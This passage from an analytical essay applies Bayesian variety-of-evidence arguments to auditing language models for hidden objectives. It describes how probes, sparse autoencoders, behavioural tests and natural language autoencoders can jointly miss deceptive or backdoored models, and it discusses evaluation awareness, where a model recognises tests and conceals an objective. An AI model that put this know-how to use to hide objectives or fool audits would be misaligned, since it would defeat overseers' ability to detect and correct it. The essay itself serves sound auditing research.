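3. The likelihood ratios of the results can then be multiplied, so two favourable results confirm the hypothesis more than either does alone.
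4. A second run of the same method can go wrong for the same reason as the first, so its result is partly predictable and adds less.
5. So if the prior and the strength of each single result are the same in both cases, favourable results from different methods confirm the hypothesis more than favourable results from one method.

Step 3 is arithmetic once we grant the first two. Steps 2 and 4 are where the critics have found trouble.

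### Instruments that may be guessing

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, challenged step 4. In their model, a hypothesis has a testable consequence, which holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. An instrument reports whether the consequence holds. The instrument is reliable, and therefore always correct, with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a favourable report with probability a whether or not the consequence holds. They compare two favourable reports from one instrument with two from separate instruments that have the same r and a.

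Separate instruments confirm the hypothesis more only if

(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

With r = a = 0.2, the left side is 0.64, so one instrument is better. If the prior is 50% and the consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true, two favourable reports from one instrument raise the probability to 88%, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 84%. A randomiser with a = 0.2 would give two favourable reports only 4% of the time, so two such reports are good evidence that the instrument is not a randomiser. With two instruments, each gives only one favourable report, which is weaker evidence that it is not a randomiser.

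This reversal doesn't apply to blind audit tools. A blind tool returns a clean result every time, so a = 1, the left side of the inequality is zero, and separate tools are always better. The same is true whenever a is at least 1/2. Repetition can be better only if a broken tool would usually raise an alarm, in which case a run of clean results is a reason to think the tool isn't broken.

In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), Claveau objected to modelling unreliable instruments as randomisers, because it is strange to assume that a broken instrument gives a new random result each time it is used. He instead modelled them as biased in one direction, which is closer to how a blind audit tool behaves, and found that separate instruments then always give stronger evidence than a single shared one. The thesis still failed in some cases where instruments were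 partly independent. According to Claveau and Grenier, this happened only when the instruments were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, so Claveau suggested that the thesis might tacitly assume fairly trustworthy sources.

Claveau and Grenier themselves showed that this rescue fails for another kind of variety. Still assuming that instruments can be biased, they compared repeated tests of one consequence with tests of two different consequences. In one example, a shared instrument is reliable with probability 75%, and each consequence holds with probability 33% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. The first favourable report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, but a second, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%. Both consequences would rarely hold together even if the hypothesis were true, so a biased instrument becomes the better explanation.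 The probability that the instrument is biased rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

A reversal of this kind requires p + q to be less than 1. For a working audit tool, p is the probability of a clean result on a clean model, which is 1 − f, where f is the false alarm rate, and q is the miss rate, m. The reversal can therefore happen only if the tool's false alarm rate is higher than its miss rate (f > m).

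Suppose that each week a monitor misses 2% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 30% of clean models, and that there is a 10% chance nobody connected it properly and it never reports anything. The probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to 1.8% after one silent week, then rises to 2.0% after a second. A working monitor would stay silent for two weeks on only 49% of clean models, so a second silent week is a reason to check the connection.

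The frequency of such reversals is harder to estimate. In the comparison with a shared instrument, Claveau and Grenier found a reversal in 28% of the possible parameter combinations. That figure weights every combination equally, including many that no real tool has, so it isn't an estimate of how often auditors will encounter a reversal.

Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, used more realistic instruments. Their reliable instruments make random errors, and their biased ones sometimes give unfavourable reports. The thesis still failed, but in a considerably smaller region, and it held in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, a summary of that work, they explain that repeating a study is better than varying it if favourable reports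 distinguish true hypotheses from false ones better when the source is biased than when it is not, however probable the bias is. A blind audit tool doesn't distinguish them at all, so in their kind of model too, two clean results give more assurance when they come from separate tools than from one tool run twice.

### Different techniques with the same doubtful assumption

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, question step 2. They distinguish ontic independence, where lines of evidence use different materials, assumptions or theories, from the conditional independence that the arithmetic requires. Many philosophers had assumed that ontic independence was enough.

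Stegenga and Menon's main example is the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists saw it with both electron and light microscopes, in cells they had fixed (chemically preserved) in several ways. Fitz-James, who named it, also claimed to see it in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes from several species, and researchers studied their function into the 1970s. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts, partly because newer ways of fixing bacteria changed what they saw. Stegenga and Menon treat this as a case of "pseudorobustness", in which the lines of evidence looked more separate than they were.

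They don't ask for methods that share nothing, which they doubt anyone has ever had. A shared assumption causes trouble when there is a real chance that it is false, since its falsity could then explain the agreement. Two microscopes can both safely rely on wave optics, for example, because nobody seriously doubts it. An auditor who lists what two methods have in common should therefore estimate how likely each item is to fail, which matters much more than how many items there are.

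Stegenga and Menon also show that results can confirm a hypothesis less together than they do separately, even when the methods are ontically independent. For example, an auditor might run two tests on 90 clean models and 10 with hidden objectives. Each test passes 60 of the clean models and 4 of the others, so a pass on either test alone lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 6.3%. But if both tests miss the same four hidden objectives and never flag the same clean model, only 30 clean models pass both tests, and the probability after two passes is 11.8%, higher than before any testing. This can't happen if the tests are conditionally independent. An auditor is unlikely to meet a case this extreme, because it requires each test to flag a third of the clean models with no overlap between them.

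### Ruling out a rival explanation

If independence is so hard to establish, perhaps auditors should choose methods on some other basis. *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* (Schupbach, 2015) outlined an alternative that judges new evidence by the rival hypotheses it eliminates. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) sets out the fuller account that Schupbach published in 2018. Suppose several methods have produced the same result, and both the hypothesis and a rival explain it. A new method adds useful variety if the hypothesis strongly predicts that it will give the same result and the rival strongly predicts that it won't. If the method does give that result, this counts against the rival and makes the hypothesis more probable.

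Brownian motion shows how this works. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules jiggling in water. Einstein later explained the motion by random collisions with molecules, but there were other possible explanations, including currents in the water and a sexual drive in the pollen. Finding the same motion in inorganic particles helped rule out a sexual drive, whereas repeating the observation with another kind of pollen would not have.

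In the Bird Labs example, the three clean results might be explained by a hidden objective that the free-customer prompt doesn't bring out. Adding a fourth technique with the same prompt can't distinguish a model like this from a clean one. Rerunning the original probe with the enterprise prompt can, even though it adds no new technique.

Adding a method that avoids the shared cause of failure can greatly increase assurance. In the earlier common-cause example with β = 0.5, the probability of a hidden objective after five clean results was 2.2%, nearly all of it because the shared cause can hide an objective from every method. A sixth clean result from a method with the same weakness would lower the probability only to 2.17%. If the shared cause is the prompt, a clean result from a sixth method that uses a new prompt without this weakness, but misses 25% of objectives for other reasons, would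 lower it to 0.55%.

An auditor can use Schupbach's account to choose the next examination, but only for rival explanations that somebody has thought of. An auditor who never suspected that the type of customer mattered would have no reason to change that part of the prompt. Harris also doubts that the account covers every case in which agreement between methods is useful, though she accepts it for Brownian motion.

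### Positive controls and what they must resemble

A positive control tests one rival explanation for a clean result, that the tool doesn't work. *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (2022) distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security because assumptions about a test's reliability may be wrong. A second test can make a claim more secure by providing evidence about the first test, as a positive control does, or back-up evidence for the hypothesis itself, as a tool that fails independently of the first does. In the worked example, one control gave more assurance than one extra tool, because a pass removed all doubt about whether the original tool was blind.

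Real controls don't remove all doubt. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, holds that failing to detect an error indicates its absence only if the test would very probably have detected the error if it existed. In an audit, the error is the kind of hidden objective the auditor fears. A tool's success at finding a different kind in a control meets Mayo's condition only if the two kinds are similar in the respects that affect detection, so that they are about equally easy to find.

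Suppose half of the tools that are blind to real hidden objectives can still find planted ones as reliably as a working tool does. Passing the control then raises the probability that the tool works from 67% to 80%, and a later clean result leaves a 3.0% probability of a hidden objective instead of 1.1%. Passing ten more controls of the same kind would not change these probabilities, because the blind tools that can find planted objectives pass as often as working tools do. If every blind tool could find planted objectives, a pass would be no evidence that the tool works, and the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result would stay at 4.3%.

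Cooney, Africa and Irving found that their lie detectors did fairly well on prompted lies but much worse on model organisms trained to hide a belief. An auditor who used prompted lies as the positive control would have passed detectors that were close to useless for catching hidden beliefs.

The control also has to go through the same steps as the audit, with the same prompt, layer, threshold and time allowed for the analysis. In the Bird Labs case, a control under the enterprise prompt would not show that the probe works under the free-customer prompt.

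The auditor may also be unsure what the control contains. Bovens and Hartmann begin with archaeologists who check a dating technique on objects that have reliable dates carved into them. They then consider checking one doubtful instrument against another on uncertain data. If the data are implausible and the reference instrument is probably unreliable, agreement between the two instruments makes both seem less reliable and lowers confidence in the original hypothesis. Auditors can face the second situation, because a model organism may not hold the belief it is supposed to be lying about. A detector that flags the model's denial as a lie has then raised a false alarm, but the auditor would record a pass.

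Harris makes a related point about scientific models. If several epidemiological models predict that a measure will end an outbreak, their agreement is first a fact about the models. To conclude anything about the actual outbreak, we also need to believe that the models are adequate for that question. Likewise, success on model organisms supports a conclusion about a deployed model only if the organisms are adequate stand-ins for it.

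All of this assumes that the tool is as likely to work on a model with a hidden objective as on a clean one. Bovens and Hartmann make the same assumption in their basic model. When they relax it, they find that support for an instrument can sometimes weaken the case for a hypothesis if the two are connected. Audit tools could easily be connected to the hypothesis in this way, because a model with a hidden objective may also behave in ways that defeat the tool. If the tool works on only a third of these models, its miss rate is 70%, and a clean result leaves a 7.2% probability of a hidden objective, however well the tool works on clean models. The relevant figure is the probability that the tool works on a model with a hidden objective, which controls on clean models don't measure.

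### Negative controls

A positive control alone can't show that a tool works, because a tool that reports a finding on every model will pass. The auditor also needs a negative control, in which there is nothing to find. Suppose a tool flags nine out of ten model organisms. If it also flags nine out of ten clean models, a null has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 10%. If it flags half of the clean models, a null lowers the probability to 2.2%, and if it flags one in ten, to 1.2%. False alarms had little effect in the earlier calculations because their rate was low, and only a negative control can establish that the rate is low.

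Some results from interpretability tools give reason to check whether the tools are reliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the large number of comparisons, found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The 2025 paper reports a similar result from a language model with random weights. The model had learned nothing, but a simple probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could predict, to some extent, whether a sentence was positive or negative.

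*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also collects earlier findings of this kind for most of the methods an auditor might use. Researchers have found plausible features with sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers, and plausible circuits in random networks. A standard statistical correction removes some of these errors. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. Probes can succeed on random networks partly because they detect information in the activations whether or not the network uses it, and even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives.

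The paper proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and comparing the results. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. But random weights are a fairly weak control for an audit, because a probe for deception might give low scores on a random network and high scores on any trained model that discusses deception. The paper also suggests randomising only part of the network or using checkpoints from partway through training. For hidden objectives, the closest control would be an ordinary trained model as similar as possible to the audited one but without the planted objective, though nobody can be certain that it has no hidden objective of its own.

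The two controls have to use the same settings. A developer who finds that a probe gives too many false alarms will probably raise its threshold, which increases the miss rate. Running the positive control at the original threshold and the negative control at the higher one would make the probe look better than it was at either.

### When unanimous results lower confidence

A long unbroken series of clean results can reduce assurance if the methods sometimes raise false alarms. If they never do, extra clean results are at worst useless. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, illustrate this with the example of a Roman pot found in Britain. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the trace element that the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time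 wherever they were made. The first five positive results make a British origin more probable. Further positives make it less probable, eventually returning it to the initial 50%, because an ordinary British pot would have produced some negatives by then.

The same thing happens in police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues used experimental estimates that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% probable, and that probability begins to fall after the third witness. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

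Gunn and his co-authors connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, had to acquit a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The Talmud's own reason was that the court had to wait until the next day to pass sentence, in the hope of finding new points for the defence. In their model, such a rule substantially reduces false convictions, though they note that judges talk to one another and so don't decide independently.

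Suppose each working test in an audit has a 40% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, with independent errors. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the whole pipeline is broken, so that no test raises an alarm whether or not there is a problem.

| Silent tests | Probability that the pipeline is dead | Probability of a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.37% |
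| 7 | 2.3% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 0.32% |
| 20 | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 30 | 21% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 69% | 6.9% |

The probability of a hidden objective is lowest after seven tests that flag nothing, then rises back toward 10% as more such results accumulate. A working pipeline would flag nothing in thirty tests on only about 4% of clean models. Broken pipelines are rare, but after thirty such results a broken pipeline is a serious possibility, and its results provide no information about the model.

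One alarm can therefore be more reassuring than none. If one of ten tests raises an alarm and the other nine are silent, the probability of a hidden objective is 0.05%, compared with 0.32% after ten silent tests, because the alarm shows that the pipeline isn't dead. An auditor shouldn't take this comparison too literally, since the calculation treats the alarm as one more noisy reading, whereas a real auditor could investigate what caused it.

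The rise depends on false alarms being independent from test to test. Suppose instead that one clean model in ten sets off every test and the rest never set off any. Most clean models would then produce thirty silent tests, and the probability of a hidden objective after that result would be about 0.12%, compared with 0.11% if there were no false alarms. In both cases the chance of a dead pipeline still limits how low the probability can go, but more silent tests don't raise it again. Before treating a long silence as suspicious, an auditor needs to know how false alarms are distributed across models as well as how common they are.

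Gunn and colleagues also show what happens if a failed test still carries some information. Confidence first falls as the failure becomes more probable, then rises again once enough weak results accumulate. An audit pipeline that had lost much of its sensitivity, but not all of it, would behave this way.

Rare faults can matter even when they don't produce a reversal. Another of their examples is a standard test for prime numbers, used in cryptography, which wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. Enough repetitions should in theory reduce the chance of error to one in 2¹²⁸. But a memory fault in the computer could make the program accept every number, and they estimate the chance of this happening within a month at about 2.6 in 10 trillion. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical error. Repeating the test more times doesn't reduce this risk, though error-correcting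 memory does.

An auditor can check that the pipeline works by including a positive control in the run. If the auditor adds a model organism, a model trained to have a known flaw, to the thirty tests and the pipeline flags it, then the pipeline was working and the clean results on the real model can be given full weight. The control has to be part of the same run, because a pass a month earlier wouldn't rule out a fault that appeared since.

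### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with two "legs" of argument, such as a record of successful tests and a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The legs use different evidence, but both rely on the specification. If the specification is too lax, the program may pass the tests and be proven to meet it without being safe.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe and a 5% chance that the specification is so lax that the tests and the proof both succeed whether or not the system is safe. If the specification is sound, the tests pass 90% of safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones, while the proof, which is hard to complete, succeeds for 30% of safe systems and 2% of unsafe ones. Passing the tests lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to 0.7%, and most of that remaining risk comes from the possibility that the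 specification is lax. A successful proof then raises the probability to 1.8%, because the proof seldom succeeds under a sound specification, so its success makes a lax one more likely.

Each part of this set-up affects the result. If the two legs relied on separate assumptions that failed independently, a favourable second leg could only help. If the proof succeeded for 90% of safe systems, it would lower the probability slightly, from 0.73% to 0.68%. If the tests were weaker, passing 10% of unsafe systems, more of the doubt would lie outside the specification, and the proof would raise the probability only from 1.75% to 1.85%.

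An AI audit can have the same structure. Behavioural tests might form one leg and an analysis of the model's internals the other, with both relying on the same description of what a hidden objective would look like. The second leg is most likely to backfire if such analyses usually find something odd even in harmless models. Finding nothing odd would then be a reason to ask whether the description was too narrow.

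## What probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and behavioural tests have in common

Two audit methods can fail together if they rely on the same narrow description of what a hidden objective looks like. They can also share prompts, learned features, training text, or the language models used to read the results, and the model under audit may recognise all the methods as tests. Each of these shared factors affects a different group of methods, so removing one makes only some of the clean results more independent.

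### Prompts

A language model's activations depend on the text it is processing. If nothing in that text brings out an objective, a probe has no trace of it to score, a sparse autoencoder has no relevant feature to list, a circuit tracer has no relevant completion to trace, and the model's answers will look ordinary. Every method that runs the model, whether white-box or black-box, therefore depends on the prompts used.

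In the Bird Labs organism, for example, the same probe worked under one system prompt and failed under another. Backdoors are a more extreme case, because the model misbehaves only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which training on human feedback, fine-tuning on honest and harmless outputs, and adversarial training together failed to remove a backdoor. The experiment tested training methods rather than audits, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger faces a similar problem.

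Even with the right prompt, an auditor can look in the wrong part of the response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.6's activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response. In one test, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, their method detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing. They think this is because the written remark took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If a signal occupies 1% of the tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time, and a probe and an SAE applied to that sample will then both miss it.

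Searching the training data avoids this problem because it doesn't involve running the model. In one experiment, an investigator agent could search the pretraining text of a model organism, which included invented documents about biases in reward models. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, even though the organism had been trained to conceal that it was exploiting those biases.

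### Concepts that somebody has named

Methods that work in very different ways can all depend on one list of suspected faults. Someone has to name a property before anyone can label examples for a probe. An auditor with thousands of SAE features to check will probably search their descriptions for words such as "deception". The designer of a behavioural test chooses a kind of misconduct and builds a scenario around it.

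Suppose a model steers customers towards one supplier and never has to lie about it. A probe for knowing falsehoods, a search for deception features and an honesty test could all give correct results without revealing anything about this objective.

Investigators can also share an assumption about where to look. The agent that found the invented documents did better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it only the pretraining text than when they added data from later stages of training. With both, it mostly searched the later data, apparently because it expected misalignment to start there. Several agents with that expectation would all look in the wrong place, even with different search tools.

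*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends using SAEs to propose concepts that nobody specified in advance, which is one way to depend less on a list of suspected faults. In practice, the paper defines a concept by a description in ordinary language. A person or a language model therefore still has to describe a feature before it can count as a finding, and may describe an unfamiliar feature as something familiar.

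### Learned dictionaries

Circuit tracers usually build their graphs from SAE features or from features learned in much the same way, so a concept with no feature in the dictionary is also missing from the graph. An audit report might still list SAEs and circuit tracing separately.

SAE features reproduce an activation only approximately, leaving some error. In the main experiments of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the features accounted for 89% of the variance in the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The 11% left in the error doesn't measure the share of the model's concepts that the SAE misses, because a concept that is rarely active contributes little variance. An SAE could omit such a concept and still account for most of the variance.

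Different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may leave out the same rare concepts because training favours common ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes one way this might happen. Some concepts may take the form of a curve or surface in activation space instead of a single direction. In a toy example where the data lie on a circle, SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divide the circle into arcs, and adding more features can reduce the error. An SAE could therefore use its capacity to represent a common concept more finely and leave out rarer ones. This would affect any SAE whose training minimises the same kind of error, though the toy example doesn't show how often it happens in large models.

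Linear probes and SAEs also both assume that models store information as directions in their activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that both methods may miss information stored nonlinearly.

To get a more independent result, an auditor might train a second SAE with a different random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

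Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, changing only the random seed. For each of the 16,384 features in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the second group only to about 8%.

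Most of the variation in features between dictionaries seems unlikely to help an auditor, although dictionaries with different features might have different gaps, which would make their misses more independent. The features that rarely reappeared tended to respond to uncommon surface patterns, such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together they also covered much the same region of the activations in every run. The researchers reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each SAE divided the plane differently.

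This work measures how often known features reappear, and can't show which concepts are missing from all 96 dictionaries. If 5% of dictionaries have the feature an auditor needs, ten picked at random will all lack it about 60% of the time. If no dictionary of that type can learn the feature, training more won't help.

Agreement between seeds isn't evidence that a dictionary is complete. In an older type of SAE, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the SAE accounted for only 83% of the variance. An auditor who chose it because its results were easier to reproduce would get a less complete picture of the activations.

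### The text that the tools learned from

The data used to train an SAE can matter more than the seed. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, tested whether SAEs could represent a small chat model's "refusal direction", a direction in its activations associated with declining a request. SAEs trained on general web text failed to break the direction down into a few interpretable features, and their most relevant feature was worse than the original direction at changing the model's behaviour. An SAE trained on chat data did better on both counts. Two SAEs trained on web text could therefore both miss refusal, even if their seeds differed.

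The same problem appeared in an earlier study that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise. Investigator agents used an SAE to examine the model with the planted objective of exploiting reward-model biases. The agents could succeed if the SAE's training data included the invented documents used to create the model, but failed if it didn't. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know which documents to include in the SAE's training data.

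An SAE's dictionary can sometimes capture a concept that was absent from its training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) removed the tench, a freshwater fish, from an image dataset and trained SAEs on the remaining classes. The SAEs could still pick out tench reasonably well, though less accurately than when training included them. It is unclear how far this applies to hidden objectives, which are much less concrete.

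An auditor can't tell from an SAE's performance whether it was trained on enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs can perform well with substantially less data than developers now use, but that their features become more reproducible with more data. An SAE could therefore pass the usual performance checks while many of its features still depended on the training run.

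*FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training SAEs on text generated by the model itself instead of outside datasets, and reports that this makes their features more consistent across seeds. In an audit, this could bring back the problem with prompts. A model that reveals its objective only in unusual circumstances will mostly produce ordinary text, and an SAE trained on that text may never learn a feature for the objective.

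Probes depend on training data too, and two probes with different designs can fail together if they are trained on the same labelled transcripts. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that the same concept can also appear differently in different contexts. They therefore tested whether methods could recognise answerable questions across several datasets.

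### Eddington's net

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh. The scientist concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Smaller creatures slip through the mesh, so catching more fish with the same net won't correct the mistake.

A second net with the same mesh is no better at catching small fish, but it can catch large ones that the first missed by chance. Suppose there are 100 fish, 20 of them small enough to slip through the mesh, and the net also misses a quarter of the other 80. One cast misses 40 fish, and two casts miss 25. Now suppose the second net has a finer mesh but misses 40% of fish of every size. Each net alone misses 40 fish, but together they miss only 16. If two audits had these miss rates and the prior probability of a hidden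 objective were 10%, two clean results would lower it to 2.7% with the same mesh and 1.7% with the finer one.

An audit can miss a problem because its prompts don't trigger it, or because the method has no concept or feature that captures it. A second method with finer features won't help with the first kind of miss if its prompts don't trigger the problem either. A second sparse autoencoder trained on the same text with a new seed probably has many of the same gaps as the first. To catch what the first method missed, a second method must differ in whatever caused the miss.

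### Language models that label features and read results

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs are still complex. No one has time to read a description of every feature or a transcript of every test, so language models now do much of this work. They label features, judge transcripts and, as investigator agents, decide what to examine next. If one model does all three jobs and doesn't recognise a certain kind of misconduct, several methods could miss it.

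Language models can be too generous when they label features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the automatic descriptions of the features could still get high scores. Checking whether features reappeared across seeds distinguished the random model from the real one much more clearly. The descriptions did contain some useful information, since GPT-5 could predict from the text alone whether a feature was stable, with an accuracy of 0.88. This experiment demonstrates false findings, but there is less direct evidence that language models cause several methods to miss the same thing.

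People can check a language model's judgements, but this doesn't remove every shared error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had two authors grade 186 of the same items as their automatic grader, and they agreed with it 97% of the time. This suggests the grader made few random mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about whether the definition that both the people and the grader applied misses something. The audited model may also belong to the same family as the models that grade it, which raises a separate question about whether audit teams are independent.

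### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, and the behavioural test will then miss any hidden objective. A probe or an SAE applied to activations from the same test may also miss it, because there is less to detect when the model isn't acting on the objective. These white-box methods won't necessarily fail, since the objective might still leave a trace in the activations while the model hides it.

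A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it has done so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unstated awareness with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text. An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a short description of a single activation, and the reconstructor reproduces the activation as closely as it can from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions, and also makes the reconstructor more accurate. The trained NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

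This process doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 so that it would start with readable text, and they acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases. The descriptions usually get the general subject right but often contain false details, such as the name of a king who isn't in the passage. The researchers therefore rely more on themes that recur at several tokens than on any single claim.

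Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. An auditor would probably not have thought to train a probe for this.

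The NLA descriptions also contained signs of evaluation awareness. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its reasoning gave no hint that it suspected a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Across 16 evaluations, the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if a grader found it in the description of any of the 50 sampled tokens. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Only on the blackmail test did the model express awareness in writing in more than 5% of transcripts. For comparison, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary use of Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing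 evaluations.

These percentages would probably be higher with a sample of 100 tokens instead of 50, so they can't be read as the model's own estimate of the chance that it was in a test. Recognising a test also isn't a sign of misconduct. Nine of the evaluations measured capabilities, and a model that has seen many exam questions in training might well recognise another.

### How independent the checks on the NLA were

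Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they corroborated their case studies with independent methods. The training examples behind the language switching are strong support, because finding them didn't involve the model's activations or the NLA. If the descriptions had been wrong, we would have had little reason to expect exactly that kind of mistake in the data.

The check in the rigged-calculator case was less independent. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer before it used the calculator, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The graph used a different technique but came from the same transcript and model. The descriptions also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but the graph didn't test that.

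Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers used three comparisons in which that belief should rise or fall. They compared evaluations with ordinary use, asked Claude to rewrite test prompts to look more realistic, and added or subtracted a direction in the activations associated with being tested. NLA-measured awareness generally changed as they expected in each comparison, although some differences after rewriting were within the noise.

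The results for all three changes depend on the same NLA and the same kind of grader, so a flaw in either could affect them all. One possible flaw is that the NLA responds to text that looks like a test, whether or not the model has identified it as a test. Comparing evaluations with ordinary use can't rule this out, because evaluations contain more of that text. Making prompts more realistic can't either, because it removes some of that text. Changing the activations directly is a better check, since the prompt stays the same. But the researchers found the direction they used for this by comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a similar prompt that didn't, so it may partly represent the topic of testing.

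Despite these doubts, a measure of awareness could help an auditor interpret clean results. Suppose the common cause in the earlier example with β = 0.5 is that the model recognises the tests and hides its objective. Suppose also that harmless models recognise tests just as often. If the auditor knows the model recognised the tests, five clean results leave the probability of a hidden objective at 10%. If the auditor knows it didn't, the same results lower the probability to 0.01%. Without that knowledge, the probability is 2.2%, as before. A real measure of awareness would make mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but the auditor could still use it to identify which clean results to discount.

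### Which methods share which parts

The table lists the parts each method usually depends on. A fault in one part can, but won't always, cause all the methods that depend on it to miss the same problem.

| Method | Audit prompts | Named concepts | Learned dictionary | Tool's training data | Language model as labeller or judge | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | Yes, for labels | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
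| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | When searching features | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Circuit tracing | Yes | When reading the graph | Usually | Yes, through its features | Often | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes | When grading descriptions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but may reveal it |
| Behavioural test | Yes | When designing scenarios | No | No | Often | Yes |
| Training-data search | No | Yes, for search terms | No | No | Often | No |

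Adding circuit tracing to an SAE changes little in the table, but adding a training-data search removes the dependence on prompts, learned dictionaries and evaluation awareness. Such a search can find the documents that taught a model about reward-model biases, but an objective might emerge from training without any document describing it.

NLAs share many parts with the other methods but may fail in different cases. Their descriptions can express ideas that have no entry in a fixed dictionary. But a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when a mechanistic method could detect it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues aren't certain that an NLA would find such information. Using an NLA with an SAE could therefore be more useful than using two SAEs.

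### Whether many fallible layers are enough

Sam Bowman of Anthropic makes an optimistic case for combining methods in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to know in advance whether a training method will work. He proposes that developers build "many largely-independent lines of defense", including interpretability audits, behavioural tests and monitoring after release. When one of these reveals a problem, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again.

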